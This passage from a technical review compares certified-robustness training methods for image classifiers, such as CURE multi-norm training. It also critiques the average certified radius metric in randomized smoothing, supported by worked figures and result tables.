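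*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024; journal version 2026) proposed a family of training methods called CURE to raise this number. Each variant computes SABR-style losses for L∞ and L2. CURE-Max trains on the larger of the two, and CURE-Random uses one loss for half of each batch and the other for the rest. CURE-Scratch adds a penalty to CURE-Max that makes the certified margins under the two norms more alike. It also adds the parts of an ordinary training update that point in the same direction as the certified update. CURE-Finetune starts from a finished L∞ network and trains it for a fifth as many epochs. The L1 results come from networks that had no L1 training.

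The table shows results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 1.0 for L1.

| Training | Natural (%) | L∞ (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, L∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| SABR-style, L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
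| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

SABR has the highest L∞ certified accuracy in the table, which is the usual metric, but its union accuracy is far below that of every CURE variant. CURE-Finetune's union accuracy is 25.8 points higher than SABR's, but its natural accuracy is 11.6 points lower. Ranking methods by L∞ accuracy or union accuracy alone would therefore hide a large loss on another metric.

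CURE raises union accuracy by 32.0 percentage points on MNIST (from 38.5% to 70.5%), 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on Tiny ImageNet, though the abstract presents these gains as the accuracies themselves. Each gain comes from a different variant: CURE-Scratch on MNIST, CURE-Finetune on CIFAR-10 and CURE-Random on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet gain is the least certain, because Jiang and colleagues verified only 170 images there, and 10.6 points correspond to 18 of them.

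At smaller radii, union accuracy adds little to certified accuracy under L∞. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2/255 for L∞, 0.25 for L2 and 0.5 for L1, SABR has 60.3% certified accuracy under L∞ and the same union accuracy. CURE-Scratch reaches 61.2%, nine more images out of 1,000, but loses 3.2 points of natural accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues also tested perturbations that none of the networks had been trained on. When an attacker can change any 2 × 2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image, both single-norm networks had a certified accuracy of zero. CURE-Random reached 16.0% and CURE-Scratch 10.1%, but CURE-Max reached only 0.1%. Training against two norms can help with a third kind of attack, though not reliably.

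*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) reports another mixed result. The study used an incomplete verifier to try to prove that networks withstand arbitrary changes to selected sets of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the verifier succeeded on 94.8% of these queries for a CURE network and 54.3% for an ordinary one. On MNIST the order reversed, with 44.5% for CURE and 96.5% for the ordinary network. The queries cover only ten images per network, and a failed proof does not show that an image is vulnerable. Singh is an author of both this study and the CURE paper.

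### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same near a given image. If an attacker has already altered that image, the certified prediction may be wrong. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input to one class, which would receive a certificate for every input. Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions by using the benchmark's correct labels, which a system in use does not have.

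This argument is weaker against an attacker who stays within the radius. If the original image lies within ε of the altered one, and the system certifies the altered one at ε, both get the same prediction, so the attack has achieved nothing. Cullen and colleagues accept this but answer that the prediction may still be wrong, and that a real attacker need not stay within the radius or use the same norm. They also derive how little of a guarantee carries over between norms. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees robustness under L2 only up to 8/255, about a sixteenth of the L2 radius in the table above. Rotations may fall outside both the L∞ and the L2 guarantees.

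They add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search. They also warn of security theatre, in which the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protection. This second worry is plausible, but they support it with research on how people respond to privacy guarantees rather than a study of people who use certified networks.

Bugs in a certifier can also undermine its guarantees. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. Someone who chose a network's initial weights could exploit the bug to make the certifier accept points that were not robust, even after robust training. A benchmark that relied on such a certifier would overstate certified accuracy.

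The best reply to Cullen and colleagues is in a paper published two years earlier, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which calls robustness within a norm a minimal requirement for critical uses. An attacker with more freedom can still make the small changes the norm allows, so a network that fails against those cannot be secure. Such robustness is therefore necessary for security, which is consistent with Cullen and colleagues' claim that it is not sufficient.

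Mangal and colleagues also point out that certified accuracy estimates how accurate a network will be on unseen data under attack. CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, with a certified accuracy of 64.41% at 2/255, should correctly classify at least about that share of new images, whatever an attacker does within the radius. Unlike adversarial accuracy, the estimate holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it needs no labels or certificates once the system is in use. It assumes that the new images resemble the test set.

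The further claim that robustness within a norm is the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness has less support. CURE's gains against patches are consistent with it. However, the L∞ network with 36.3% certified accuracy had only 6.0% under L2, and certified training made networks worse at handling changes in brightness.

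## Average certified radius: a summary number that rewarded the wrong training

Average certified radius (ACR) is the average size of the region around a test image in which the prediction provably stays correct. Since 2020, many researchers have used it to rank training methods for randomized smoothing, which CTBENCH mostly leaves out. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR even if it ignores its input. They also raised the ACR of real networks by neglecting difficult images. Their case against ACR is strong, but their tables suggest that the training it encouraged was less harmful than they argue.

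### How smoothing certifies an image

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the class that an ordinary network, the base classifier, chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable this vote is. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the correct class. If pA is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

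R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with 90% probability.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. If the base classifier gets 99,000 of the 100,000 right, the bound is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.57. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 2080 Ti.

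Even if the model classifies every copy correctly, the bound stays slightly below 1. With n copies and an error rate of α, it is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001. The largest possible radius is therefore 3.81σ. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ. Increasing σ raises this limit much more easily, but the extra noise makes images harder to recognise.

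### One number for a whole curve

Smoothing gives each image its own certified radius, so certified accuracy can be plotted as a curve that falls as the required radius grows. Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each. On ImageNet, it was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *MACER* that two such curves are hard to compare unless one is higher everywhere. They therefore also reported ACR, which averages R over all test images and counts misclassified images as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve.

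On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues' training method MACER had a higher average certified radius (ACR) than SmoothAdv, an older method based on adversarial attacks (0.556 versus 0.538). But at radius 0.75, SmoothAdv certified 47% of images and MACER only 43%. The ranking by ACR is also uncertain, because Zhai and colleagues found that MACER had the higher ACR at all three noise levels they tested, while Sun and colleagues later found that SmoothAdv did at the same three.

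Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes and a classifier labels every image "cat". Noise never changes the label, so pA is 1 for cat images and 0 for all others. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, each cat image gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ and every other image gets zero, so the ACR is 0.381σ.

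At σ = 1 the constant classifier's ACR is 0.381, compared with 0.534 for a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images in the simplest way. But more noise doesn't reduce the constant classifier's accuracy, so at σ = 2.25 its ACR would be 0.857, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in Sun and colleagues' paper. Papers usually compare methods at the same σ, though, where the constant classifier would score lower. Sun and colleagues also prove that its ACR grows without limit at a fixed σ as the number of copies increases, but this has little practical importance because matching their best result at σ = 1, 0.844, would take more than 10¹⁷ copies per image.

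The number of copies can still change a ranking. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier for two balanced classes with a classifier that gets 90% of the votes right on every input. The table shows both classifiers' ACRs at σ = 1, and its last row repeats the calculation for the usual number of copies.

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | 90% of votes right on every input |
|---|---|---|
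| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The lead changes twice, and the constant classifier stays ahead from 200 copies onwards, although it is wrong on half of the inputs and the other classifier is right on all. Certified accuracy at radius 1 with 100,000 copies would be 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other.

### Why easy images dominate the average

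The radius grows slowly while the vote is close and very quickly when it is almost unanimous:

| pA | Radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ |
| 0.76 | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ |
| 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the radius and takes only nine more correct votes per thousand on an image the network already classifies reliably. Raising pA from 0 to 0.76 takes 760 more correct votes per thousand and adds slightly less. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing. At the highest pA that 100,000 copies can certify, the radius grows about 1,400 times as fast with pA as it does just above 0.5.

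This steepness makes gradients explode when a network is trained to maximise the radius directly. Zhai and colleagues had solved that problem by giving no further reward beyond a set radius. In their settings this limit was 4σ, just above the largest radius that evaluators could certify, so training still rewarded improvements to nearly unanimous votes.

### Raising ACR by neglecting hard images

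Sun and colleagues tested whether deliberate neglect of hard images would raise ACR. They started from Gaussian training, which simply trains the base classifier on noisy images, and made three changes for CIFAR-10:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they permanently discarded training images with pA below 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.
- They showed the network easy images more often, in proportion to a rough estimate of the certified radius from 16 noisy copies. An image with 16 correct votes appeared about 1.6 times as often as one near the bottom of the scale.
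- When random noise failed to fool the network, they used PGD to search for noise of the same length that did. Hard images rarely needed this search, because ordinary noise already fooled the network.

The table compares the result with Gaussian training and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR. The last five columns give certified accuracy at different radii, in percent. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images the smoothed classifier gets right without an attack.

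| σ | Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.564 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0 |
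| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 |

The new training has the highest ACR at every noise level, but over three seeds its lead over CAT-RS disappears at σ = 0.25, is tiny at σ = 0.5, and is clear only at σ = 1. On ImageNet, without the reweighting step, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the ACR gain that the best earlier methods made over Gaussian training.

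This gain came partly from sacrificing accuracy on hard images. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier's test accuracy falls from 51.5% to 42.0%, but the average radius of the correctly classified images nearly doubles, from 1.04 to 2.01. Each ACR is the accuracy multiplied by this average radius. Sun and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could likewise have a high ACR without ever learning some people's faces.

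### How much of the blame belongs to ACR

Sun and colleagues conclude that ACR has strongly biased the field, and want researchers to stop using the metric. No rebuttal seems to have appeared, but some of the evidence supports the opposite view.

SmoothAdv also lowers accuracy at radius 0, but it dates from 2019, before Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR, so the metric can't have caused that drop. The paper's ImageNet table also has an exception to the claim that all leading methods sacrifice hard images. At σ = 1, CAT-RS matches Gaussian training's 43.6% accuracy at radius 0 and has higher certified accuracy at every other radius listed.

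The effect of each change is also less simple than the overall result suggests. These are the CIFAR-10 results for σ = 1:

| Changes to Gaussian training | ACR | Radius 0 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) | Radius 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.534 | 51.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| discarding | 0.665 | 46.8 | 28.7 | 12.6 |
| reweighting | 0.695 | 49.9 | 29.8 | 13.6 |
| noise search | 0.690 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
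| discarding and reweighting | 0.736 | 48.8 | 31.4 | 15.2 |
| reweighting and noise search | 0.818 | 39.7 | 29.9 | 20.1 |
| all three | 0.844 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 20.6 |

Discarding and reweighting together lowered certified accuracy by 2.7 points at radius 0 and raised it at every larger radius that Sun and colleagues list. At σ = 0.25, the drop was only 0.2 points. The larger losses came from combining reweighting with the noise search. Discarding hard images as well raised accuracy at radius 0 by 1.6 to 3.2 points, depending on σ. Perhaps some images are unrecognisable under so much noise, and training on them only hinders learning.

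Discarding and reweighting alone produced about half to three quarters of CAT-RS's gain in ACR over Gaussian training. Directly neglecting hard images therefore explains much of the progress in ACR, but matching the best methods also required the noise search.

Whether this was the wrong training depends on which radius matters. Someone who needs protection at radius 1.5 would prefer 29.0% to the 13.1% that Gaussian training reaches with its best σ. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

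### The proposed replacements

When everyone uses the same number of copies and the same error rate, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across all σ at each radius, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2019. This removes the steep weighting, because an image counts once at each radius it reaches, and lets readers choose the radius they need.

By this standard, however, the training that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit ACR ranks first on CIFAR-10 at all ten radii above zero that they list, and Gaussian training ranks first only at radius 0. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance, but the replacement for ACR clearly does not show that the method is a trick. Readers still have to weigh the gains at larger radii against the loss at radius 0.

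To compare results across different numbers of copies, they recommend publishing the empirical distribution of pA, which gives the share of test images with pA above each value. Anyone can convert it to certified accuracy without running the network again. For example, a cheap device might use only 100 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.01. Certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1 then requires a pA of at least 0.81. Sun and colleagues' network reaches that pA on 31.6% of images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. With 100,000 copies, the figure for the same radius is 36.5%.

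For a fixed σ and number of copies, this distribution contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy, since each pA corresponds to one radius. The distribution also applies to other sampling budgets, but it often doesn't show which network is better. Sun and colleagues call one network better only if it has a larger share of images above every pA from 0.5 to 1. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats the earlier method SmoothMix by this rule, but no method beats Gaussian training, which is best at low pA. Pareto fronts that cross also don't show which method is better overall.

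The distribution also leaves out some certificates. The formula for R assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival class. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, work with a formula that uses the runner-up's actual share and can certify images with pA below one half. If the correct class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the radius is

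(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)) ≈ 0.36σ.

A distribution that starts at 0.5 counts this image as a failure.

### Reporting since 2025

Some later papers report more than an average. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents a method that chooses a noise level for each image. Its main tables give certified accuracy at a range of radii, without ACR. They show that on ImageNet the method is 7.0 points ahead of an earlier one at radius 1 but 8.2 points behind at radius 2. One experiment reuses a network from the ACR study as the specialist for large radii, because it performs best there. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy and separately examines borderline images, for which a small error in pA can decide whether the image gets a certificate.

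Papers still use ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how much it falls when evaluators use fewer noisy copies. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports accuracy at several radii but can select σ by the area under the certified accuracy curve, which in classification equals ACR. The average can therefore influence which network a paper presents even when it doesn't appear in the results.

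The median radius also has problems. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports it alongside certified accuracy at two radii, using 200 noisy copies of each input. On one dataset, certified accuracy is 100% at both radii for every σ, while the median radius rises from 0.456 to 0.913 to 1.826 as σ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. These medians match the largest radii that 200 copies can certify at an error rate of 0.001, so they reflect the settings and are of little use for comparing networks. On another dataset, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 increases the median from 0.762 to 0.958 but lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 79% to 67%.

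### Certified accuracy at one fixed radius

Certified accuracy at a fixed radius, the usual metric for CNN7, avoids ACR's worst flaw. A constant classifier scores only 10% on ten balanced classes, however much noise or computation is used. Making an easy image safer also doesn't raise the score. With σ = 0.5 and a required radius of 0.5, an image needs a pA of about 0.84 to be certified, so raising pA from 0.80 to 0.90 adds a certified image, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 does not change the score.

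The two metrics can therefore rank networks differently. At σ = 1, training with only discarding and reweighting gave slightly higher certified accuracy at radius 1 than training with all three changes, and 6.8 points higher accuracy at radius 0. But the network trained with all three changes had a much higher ACR.

Certified accuracy at one radius can still reward giving up on hard images, because correct answers without a certificate don't count. At σ = 1, Sun and colleagues' network is 7.3 points ahead of the Gaussian one at radius 1 but 9.5 points behind at radius 0, a loss that the radius-1 figure alone would hide. Retuning in CTBENCH produced the same kind of trade-off at 2/255.

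Both metrics also depend on the computing budget, meaning the number of noisy copies for smoothing and the verifier's timeout for CNN7. But Sun and colleagues tested their training changes only with smoothing, so their results don't show whether discarding hard training images would also raise certified accuracy for methods based on interval bounds.
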